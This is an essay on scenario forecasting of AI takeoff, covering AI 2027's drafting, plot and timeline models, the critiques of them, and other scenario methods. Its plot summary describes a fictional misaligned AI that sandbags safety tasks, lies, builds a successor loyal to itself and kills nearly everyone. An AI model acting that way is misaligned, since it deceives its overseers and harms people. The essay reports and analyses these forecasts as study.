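# Narrative scenarios as a way of forecasting AI takeoff and the decisions of AI companies

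## What scenario forecasting is and where it came from

A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of future events that its authors offer as their best guess at one possible course. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the form to describe the years in which AI systems might take over AI research, and in which companies and governments would have to decide what to do about it, because that period is hard to capture in a chart or a survey. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. It follows a fictional American AI company from mid-2025 until humans either lose control or narrowly avoid losing it. The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and his co-authors called the text their "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy, while granting that it showed one of many possible futures.

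Scenario planning, speculative fiction and probability forecasts can all look like this from a distance. The differences show up if one puts the same question to each. Take the question of when an AI system will be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only faster and more cheaply. (Kokotajlo and his colleagues call such a system a superhuman coder.)

A scenario forecast presents its prediction as an event with causes and consequences. For example, in one scenario the fictional company OpenBrain builds a model called Agent-3 in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms only four times faster, because coding is not the only bottleneck.

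A probability forecast assigns chances to different years but doesn't describe how events would unfold. The same team published one alongside the story. All of its forecasters put 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2030 after he allowed for factors outside the model.

Scenario planning means writing several contrasting futures and testing a plan against all of them, usually without probabilities. For example, a ministry that pays for programmers' training might write one future in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, one in which it arrives in 2045 and one in which it never does, then ask whether its budget makes sense in each. The ministry doesn't have to decide which future is most likely. Neither does a novelist writing about the last human engineer at a company, who can choose whatever year suits the book.

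Critics of *AI 2027* challenge it most strongly on the line between forecast and fiction. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo said that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. Readers can't see that difference in intent on the page. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, also blurred the line by rewriting the team's draft several times to make it more engaging, so the content is a forecast but much of the presentation is storytelling.

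"Best guess" also needs careful reading. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event, while the median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spread the remaining 48% thinly over later years. Her modal year is 2027, but she sees only a 25% chance of AGI by the end of that year, and her median is 2029. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, was blunter than the website. Kokotajlo's own median for when AI research starts to speed itself up had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, the others had even later medians,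 and Alexander suggested reading the text as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Anyone who took the title as the date by which the team thought AGI more likely than not had misread it, though the title makes that mistake easy.

### From nuclear war to vignettes

The practice is much older than worry about AI. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end. He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He thought officials avoided the subject, and that a sequence of concrete steps would give them something to reason about. He didn't claim that any of the scenarios would happen.

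Pierre Wack took the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. Before the oil shock of October 1973, his group gave Shell's managers several scenarios for the oil market, including one in which the producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. Wack wanted managers to notice how far their plans depended on cheap and plentiful oil and to look at the market afresh, though people often retell the episode as a successful prediction. Kahn and Wack both considered a scenario successful if it widened the range of things people were prepared to think about.

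The form reached AI forecasting through a small online vignettes workshop run with AI Impacts, a think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), posted on 15 June 2021, invited people to meet online on 25 and 26 June. Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organised the event and had held a trial day some months before. Kokotajlo told Sun that the workshop took place in 2019, just after he left graduate school, but then said he must have misremembered, because his 2021 scenario seemed to have grown out of it. A fuller copy of the notice, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, lists his employer at the time as the Center on Long-Term Risk, so 2019 is probably the year he started at AI Impacts, not the year of the workshop.

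Over the two days, participants were to write plausible future histories, read one another's, criticise the implausible parts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), revise and repeat. The writing did not need literary merit. Kokotajlo recalled to Sun that people understood the task in two quite different ways. Some, including him, started from the present and attached dates to events. Many others invented a character and described a day in her life; his mock example had a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. A 2021 vignette credited only to Katja illustrates the storytelling approach, though it may not have come from the workshop. It describes Pepi, a hand-sized disk that its owner carries around in 2025 and that recommends the omelette. The vignette includes a date but mainly conveys what living with such a device would be like, so it would be hard to judge as right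 or wrong.

The organisers' aims at this stage were still fairly close to Kahn's and Wack's. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a page from that October, lists checking that abstract views about AI have some plausible concrete version, building intuitions, noticing themes that recur across stories, and filling out the space of possible futures so as to reduce bias. All of that calls for many stories, none of them privileged. (The page also admits that the project had no systematic way of choosing an unbiased selection, which matters if reducing bias is the point.)

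Kokotajlo took a different approach in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which gave the most realistic detailed trajectory he could manage. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued year by year. He wrote the first half at the workshop and the harder second half afterwards, and posted the result on 6 August 2021. He had noticed that most stories are "written backwards", with the author arranging events to reach a known ending, whereas real events unfold forwards. He also thought that serious discussion of AI stayed too abstract. The researcher Paul Christiano had written stories of AI going wrong that people found helpful, but they had no dates or numbers. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, had asked for someone to describe the state of the world in every year up to an "intelligence explosion", because he couldn't produce even one consistent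 version himself except for a ridiculously fast one.

The post describes erratic, entertaining chatbots in 2022, a peak of hype in 2023, AI-written propaganda in 2024, AIs that play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, and useful AI assistants in 2026. It stops there, although Kokotajlo had meant to continue "until the story reaches singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." OpenAI hired him about a year later and, according to Alexander, the job limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, which became *AI 2027*. Two other writers, L Rudolf L and Josh C, wrote scenarios in the meantime. Alexander credits them but claims that his own team's scenario is more detailed and better supported by research.

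The workshop's collection of vignettes did not commit anybody to a particular future, but the post offered a single trajectory under its author's name as the most plausible one he knew of. That commitment makes scenario forecasting a separate practice. It is less clear exactly what he committed to, because a cross-post of 7 August 2021, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, presents the story as a median, and four years later the same lead author built *AI 2027* around a mode.

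### The plot of *AI 2027*

In the scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to help with its own research in early 2026, which makes its progress on algorithms 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the sense of an arms race grows. Agent-3, a superhuman coder, arrives in March, and takeoff begins. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond human ability.

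By September Agent-4 is a better researcher than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its makers did not intend. The evidence for this is inconclusive. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity keep detecting thoughts of takeover and deception. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the government joins OpenBrain's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

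In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, the AIs win the trust of both governments, and in mid-2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build a weaker model whose reasoning they can read. Humans stay in control, but Alexander says an aligned outcome by default leaves power with a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and US officials.

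In the scenario, the whole takeoff, from a superhuman coder to an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, lasts from March to December 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues called that pace roughly their median guess and thought the actual takeoff could be up to about five times slower or faster. They also said the scenario is less certain after the end of 2026, because up to then they were mostly extending existing trends, while afterwards each speed-up leads to the next.

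The committee vote is the story's main branch point, where a decision or event determines which way the story goes. Both versions are the same up to the vote, and if two of the ten members change sides, humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them, and then went back to write a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. The vote's importance is therefore partly a result of how the scenario was written, though it could also be read as a finding about how much may depend on a single decision inside an AI company. The team preferred the choice to slow down but did not offer either ending as advice. Their recommendations came in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a recorded discussion of it, describe as what the team thinks should happen instead.

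### What there is to test

Kahn didn't present his nuclear war scenarios as predictions, so nobody faults him for wars that never happened. Scenario forecasters promise more than he did. They hope that writing a scenario will teach the writer something, that reading it will teach the reader something, and that a fair part of it will come true. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

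Kokotajlo thinks that writing a scenario improves its author's judgment. He told Sun that working through the 2020s year by year made him consider what chatbots would say when people asked about their feelings, and how companies would respond by training them to give a dull official answer. He doubts that he would have thought of this otherwise. That seems believable, and it is evidence that writing scenarios produces new ideas. But his recollection can't show whether those ideas are right more often than the ideas of someone who spent the same months on trend lines.

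Reading a scenario may not always improve the reader's judgment, and scenario writers have hoped for different effects. Kokotajlo wants to use scenarios to tell a wider public what specialists already suspect. Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or get people to say specifically why they disagreed. A reader who can name the step she rejects has probably gained something. But a timeline can start to feel plausible without being any more probable, and a vivid story might make a bad forecast feel plausible as readily as a good one.

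Scenarios don't come true literally, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect them to. He told Sun that the chance of exactly this story happening was "extremely small". Readers can still check how many of the dated claims held up, and whether they did so more often than someone else's claims about the same dates. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that anyone who later used the story's errors against his judgment should produce their own trajectory from that year, as detailed as his and more accurate. That is a fair demand to make of a critic with hindsight, but it leaves out forecasters who would have answered the same questions with a probability and no story.

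## How AI scenarios are written

Writing a rival trajectory, as Kokotajlo demands of critics, takes a lot of work. In *forecasts vs. fiction* he guessed that *What 2026 looks like* had taken him two months at half-time, or one person-month, and that *AI 2027* had taken five people more than half a year of full-time work, or at least 30 person-months. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland instead named three full-time authors (himself, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen) and a part-time one, Romeo Dean. The three full-time authors alone would account for 27 person-months in the nine months after Larsen joined, so Lifland's account implies roughly the same total as Kokotajlo's.

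### Drafting, scrapping and redrafting

Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of the year. All three worked on every part of the story, and Dean forecast security and compute (the processing power available for AI).

Kokotajlo and colleagues drafted their scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, beginning with the stretch up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they discarded the whole draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, which is easy to believe of the first draft. But they wrote the second already knowing where the first had led, so its ending can't have been quite as open as the method suggests.

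When the AI Futures Project team reached 2027 in writing their scenario, they paused to play tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act for companies, governments and AIs during a crisis. They considered turning one of these games directly into the scenario, but instead wrote their own plot and borrowed ideas from the games. A game takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027 of the story because, the team explains on its *About Us* page, this is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team gives different counts of these games: about 25 in the scenario's introduction, "more than a dozen" in the credits, and over 30 when advertising the exercise to new players. The team may be counting different things in each place.

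The largest round of feedback came at the end of December 2024, when more than 100 people commented on a draft. The team spent the next couple of months working through the comments and building the website while Alexander rewrote the text. Lifland says Alexander spent far less time on the scenario than anyone else but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

The commenters included congressional staffers and people from Washington think tanks. The team asked them about politics, which no trend line covers, but their answers didn't help much. In an early draft, California's proposed AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. The real bill failed, and the published story has no meaningful AI regulation. The team avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it. For 2028, they asked around, found that nobody knew who would win, and chose Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo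 told Sun not to read much into that choice.

Lifland admits that the team never worked out exactly what it was optimising for when it chose events. A scenario that always takes the likeliest next step can leave out shocks that will probably happen at some point. If there is a 3% chance of some shocking event each month, the likeliest outcome in any single month is that nothing happens, so the story never contains a shock, however long it runs. Yet the chance of at least one shock over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team therefore tried to include some strange events. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more, though critics can point to each one as improbable.

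AI 2027 has a second, slowdown ending to show what success might look like and which decisions separated it from disaster. Its writers also worried that a single ending would make them seem too sure of it. They tried for some time to write a version in which humanity survives even if two or three months of extra safety work isn't enough, but gave up because they couldn't find believable geopolitics that allowed a longer delay. In the slowdown ending they published, a few months happen to be enough. Their failure is some evidence that a long pause would be hard to arrange, but they may also have failed because they knew less about diplomacy than about AI.

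### One six-month step

The second half of 2026 in *AI 2027* shows what a single step of this method involves.

| Part of the step | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting point | OpenBrain's AI helpers make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. The best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. |
| Trend | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its own chips lag the frontier by about three years. |
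| Actors and incentives | China's leader distrusts software companies but hears from hawks that he is losing a race. DeepCent has talent and too few chips. Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, perhaps only once. OpenBrain wants to stay ahead of China and its American rivals. |
| Choice | China pools its AI research under DeepCent, sends it over 80% of new chips, and holds off the theft until Agent-2 exists in early 2027. |
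| Discarded alternatives | Steal Agent-1 immediately. Blockade or invade Taiwan. Leave the companies alone. |

The starting point pushes China to act because OpenBrain's lead would otherwise grow. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms. If OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast and nothing else changes, its overall pace is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 times what it was. It would then make seven and a half months of progress in six months. A rival that started six months behind and kept to the old pace would be seven and a half months behind at the end of that period.

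Whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for Agent-2 is less clear. Agent-1 makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast, so the gains are 50% and 200%. On that measure alone, waiting is better if the later theft is more than a quarter as likely to succeed as the earlier one. But this ignores the months in which a stolen Agent-1 would already have been useful, which might matter a lot to a government that feared losing the race quickly.

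The timing of China's theft also matters for the climax of AI 2027. If China stole Agent-1 in mid-2026, and OpenBrain noticed and tightened its security, Agent-2 would stay out of reach. DeepCent would probably be further behind by September 2027, and the committee would vote on Agent-4 without a rival two months behind. A writer who has already planned the committee scene therefore has a reason to make China wait that is unrelated to how Chinese officials think. I know of no evidence that this influenced AI 2027, but anyone redrafting a finished plot faces the temptation. To its credit, AI 2027 includes the main alternatives as questions that Chinese leaders ask themselves, so a reader can pick one and write the other branch.

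### Where the numbers came from

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Lifland described a less orderly process to AXRP than many readers had assumed. They thought the team had built the models first and then written a story to illustrate them.

The compute forecast comes closest to what readers assumed. The team did much of the work early and copied the results into the scenario. They could also correct the figures later, because a somewhat different number of chips rarely changes what anyone in the story does. The team didn't know what goals the AIs would have, so they listed hypotheses and gave the fictional AIs the one they thought most likely. Lifland recalls giving that hypothesis a probability of only about 10% or 20%.

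The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's own median when the project started, which was only an informed hunch. In early 2024 he thought AIs were already good at most things except long tasks, where they have to plan, notice mistakes and change course over many steps. Companies had barely begun training for this, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also extended the trends on benchmarks and couldn't find one that would stay unbeaten past 2027.

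The timelines and takeoff supplements came after the story and, according to Lifland, mostly explained the authors' reasoning. The takeoff work did affect the spacing between milestones. But moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have been a "pretty large amount of work", and the team made few changes. They kept the story's dates even when Kokotajlo moved his median back to 2028 because of the evidence.

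Scenario writing can fail when the plot makes the forecast hard to revise. A date in a finished story is harder to change than one in a spreadsheet because it is tied to elections, chip supplies, the state of China's industry and, in this case, the title. As writers add detail, they need more evidence before a revision seems worth the trouble, even though the detail has made them no surer of the date.

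Kokotajlo has defended the decision. He says that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible, and that a delay of one year didn't change the implications. With the first point he concedes the problem, since it means that only a drastic result could have moved the date. Lifland's reasoning casts doubt on the second. He thinks slow progress towards automated coding would suggest that each advance takes more compute and research than expected, in which case takeoff would probably be slower as well. Kokotajlo leaned the other way in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), suggesting that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then. Whichever of them is right, a later story should also have had a different pace.

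The timelines model behind the scenario's headline date got little scrutiny. The team estimates that it took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Reviewers of the later drafts received the model's write-up, but almost none seem to have read it. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied independent estimates, but the team mainly wanted their numbers and didn't ask them to check the model's structure.

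### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a very long critique of AI 2027's timeline models, after reading the code as well as the text.

The simpler of the team's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and looks at how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The team started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months, guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculated when AIs would reach it.

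The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% went to growth slower than exponential.) Leaving aside any help that AIs give to AI research, the total time for all the superexponential doublings is a geometric series:

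4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Exponential growth doubles the horizon ten times in 45 months, from 15 minutes to 256 hours. Superexponential growth fits infinitely many doublings into the same period, so the horizon becomes infinite.

titotal's most striking objection was that the starting horizon appears nowhere in that formula. Someone could start the curve at a nanosecond and require a horizon of a trillion years for a superhuman coder, and the curve would still get there before the end of 2029. The present ability of AI systems, which one would expect to matter a great deal, hardly affects the answer.

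The model also left out uncertainty about some important inputs. It ran many simulations and drew most inputs from a range, but every run used exactly 15 minutes for the starting horizon and exactly 10% for the shrinkage of the doublings. The 10% figure is among the most influential in the model, and the authors had little evidence for it.

titotal also drew two curves that matched METR's eleven data points about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. When titotal ran the team's model backwards, it implied that AI research was going about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the team's forecasters, had put the benefit from AI tools at 3% to 30%.

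The team preferred its more elaborate method, which starts by estimating when AIs will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds estimates of the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. titotal found that the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland answered that the curve had informed those dates, but the dates differed from it a good deal.

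### The reply and the new model

The AI 2027 team replied briefly at the time and at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes.

One mistake concerned how much AI help speeds up AI research. The speed-up starts at a factor of about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those numbers, about 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. The code therefore overstated the speed-up from half-developed AIs compared with what he intended. Fixing this bug made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections and improvements that followed from the two critiques, plus a few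 of the team's own, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The authors call this sort of revision normal and note that 30% is still a lot. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but more than two years of the model's forecast came from errors and shortcuts in a program that few people had checked. Lifland's overall median was already 2030, partly because he expected the model to have flaws he couldn't see, so his own estimate held up better here than his model's.

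The authors agreed that their thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped when they published, but concluded that the 45% probability they gave it had been too low. Their main argument rests on METR's definition of time horizon, which measures tasks by how long humans take. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. They also argued that someone who can manage a hundred-year project needs few new skills to manage a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many unrelated things.

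As for the nanosecond, they replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of doubling the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable way to use the model, but the user has to know which inputs belong together.

I find their case for some superexponential curve stronger than their case for this one. Lifland tested the formula by estimating how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his estimates implied. Compared with those estimates, the formula was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he hadn't found a better one that was about as simple.

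titotal's wider complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of a shoddy toy model, when they would do better to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team agreed about looking for such plans. But they pointed out that someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on some date for AGI whether or not she writes it down, and they preferred "vibes+modeling" to vibes alone.

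At the end of December 2025 the team released a new model to replace the old one, covering automated coding, automated research judgment and the final progress to superintelligence in a single system. With median settings and superexponential growth in both models, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to giving AI helpers less credit for speeding up research before they can fully automate coding. In the old model, if AIs doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, as though ideas never got harder to find. Another year came from slower expected growth in compute and staff, and another from counting the compute that experiments use up. The last year came from revised settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend. The team said that better modelling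 had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress ran away. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if the AIs improve only in research judgment. Progress still runs away in 38% of the simulations.

The new model gives more weight to superexponential growth, the feature that titotal criticized most strongly. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives such growth a probability of about 90%, though the forecast date has moved years later for other reasons. The plot barely changed, because it had never depended much on the model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected "basically the same sequence of events", perhaps a year or two later and with no company as far ahead as OpenBrain. This should reassure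 readers who found the plot convincing on other grounds more than those who trusted it because of the graphs.

### Five scenarios from nine questions

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, starts from the factors that could shape the future rather than from a favourite date. Its method, morphological analysis, consists of listing these factors, giving each a few possible values, and removing inconsistent combinations.

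CFG began in August 2024 with 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question. The questions included whether AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times faster, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

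Nine such questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers went through pairs and triplets of answers and dropped those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. For example, they excluded an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security emergency until automated research was speeding up its progress. In *AI 2027*, however, China pools its research while OpenBrain's speed-up is only 1.5, well short of CFG's threshold of three. If fear of future AI is enough to start a race, CFG excluded some futures it should have kept.

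CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". That makes sense for a planning exercise, but it means that the number of scenarios that turn out badly doesn't indicate how likely disaster is. CFG considered giving probabilities and decided against it.

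The researchers grouped what was left into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and eventually settled on five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Scenarios with similar beginnings share the same text until an event separates them, and they can split again near the end. In one ending of Plateau, a huge training run in 2027 disappoints and nobody trains a larger model the following year. In the other, the run goes better, but cyberattacks then hold back progress.

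Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on CFG's scenarios. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that competition would end in open conflict, but some of the feedback suggested a long standoff instead, so CFG kept both endings. Agreement between CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* isn't independent confirmation, because the experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland and CFG used *AI 2027*'s compute projections as an upper bound.

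CFG wrote its stories first, then openly chose growth rates to match. The largest training run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, with both rates declining over time. CFG asked readers to compare the curves with one another and not to rely on any single figure. Fitting the numbers to the story does less harm here than in *AI 2027*, because CFG didn't offer any of its five scenarios as its best guess.

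### A workshop for locating disagreement

Lifland also helped run a scenario workshop in 2024 to find out where forecasters disagree. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then met in groups of three to read, discuss and revise one another's work.

The organisers gave the groups a question to ask at every stage: if I saw this person's scenario come true up to here, what would my median date for superintelligence be? They asked similar questions about the chance that humans lose control and the chance of a good future.

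Suppose Ana's median forecast for superintelligence is 2045, and Ben has written a scenario that reaches it in 2030. When Ana assumes that the first two stages of his scenario happen, her median stays at 2045. When she also assumes the third, in which AIs take over most coding at the leading companies, it moves to 2032. She and Ben now know that they disagree mostly about whether the third stage will happen and hardly at all about what would follow, which they couldn't have learned from their original dates alone.

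Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form said the workshop had been a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Lifland thought its main value was getting people to do something they had already been meaning to do. When Dean ran a version for a student group, he dropped the questions about superintelligence and doom and had people forecast scores on seven AI benchmarks. He later thought three benchmarks would have been enough. Nobody appears to have checked whether the exercise improved participants' forecasts.

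## How probable a detailed story can be

A scenario forecast claims that a whole series of events will happen, so its probability depends on how likely each event is once the earlier ones have happened. The chain rule of probability gives the exact relation. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each event added to a story multiplies the story's probability by another factor. Suppose a scenario has ten steps and its author is 80% sure of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If she is 90% sure of each, the chance rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so by her own estimates the story still has about a 65% chance of going wrong somewhere.

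No factor can be greater than 1, so adding a detail lowers the story's probability, or leaves it unchanged if the detail was certain to follow anyway. A detailed story therefore can't be more probable than the bare claim it contains, although people often judge it to be. Reading the story can still reasonably lead someone to take the claim more seriously, for example if they couldn't previously see any route from chatbots to a lost war with machines.

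Ignoring the "given" in the formula can cause a large error. Take two events from *AI 2027*: China steals the leading American model, and by the autumn a Chinese company is only two months behind. Suppose a forecaster gives the theft a 30% chance and the close race a 25% chance. Multiplying these gives 7.5%. But theft is the main way the Chinese company could catch up, so she might put the chance of a close race at 70% if the theft happens. The correct probability of both events is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, almost three times as high.

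In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supposed that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, and treated them as independent "for simplicity". The result is about 4 in 100 billion. He has a point that *AI 2027* should have attached probabilities to steps such as a new kind of AI memory or a particular political decision. But the tiny result comes mostly from assuming independence. If the first event has a 5% chance and each later one has a 50% chance once the others before it have happened, the chance of all eight is about 0.04%, ten million times higher. Most of the events in *AI 2027* follow from AI speeding up AI research, so they are far from independent.

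### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of this kind of calculation call it the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site about mathematics and AI, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures implied 25%.

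A low estimate in August may have been reasonable. Silver's mistake was probably in the numbers he chose for the later stages. A Trump who had already got through four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. It's hard to imagine being surprised four times and then revise one's picture of the race as much as real surprises would require.

According to Arbital, people also tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a convention fight, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. Arbital quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concluded that the whole method was "doomed" and that nobody should use it.

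That goes too far, because the multiplication is valid and the problem is the numbers people put into it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defended the method after Yudkowsky called jefftk's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) an "egregious" example of the fallacy. jefftk answered that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the rates at which people complete each step, which works much better than guessing the overall rate.

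Businesses can usually measure those rates, but nobody has a record of past AI takeoffs from which to measure them. jefftk conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising steps as if they had really happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Small errors in the probability of each step also compound. If someone gives each of ten steps 80% when 90% would have been right, she gets 11% for the whole story instead of 35%.

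### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is probably the most careful use of the method on AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered it in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and the last column shows the probabilities multiplied together.

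| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AIs learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
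| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage objection and admitted that any chain of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argued that their steps were general enough to cover the alternative routes, and that they had properly estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. For example, they thought that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face more regulation and a greater risk of war, because people would fear losing their jobs and rival governments would fear losing power. Assuming that the earlier steps have happened can therefore lower the probability of a later step as well as raise it.

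Their answer is still very sensitive to the inputs. Ten steps at 58% each would give the same 0.4%, while ten at 79% would give about 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that getting above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities. But that judgment is the kind of feeling Arbital warns against, and 79% per step doesn't look extreme.

Their result also doesn't transfer to *AI 2027*, where takeoff starts inside data centres and most robots come later. A company could pay far more than $25 an hour to run an AI researcher if its work were good enough. Removing the robot and cost requirements from the table raises the total to about 4%, even with the other numbers unchanged.

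### The exact story and others like it

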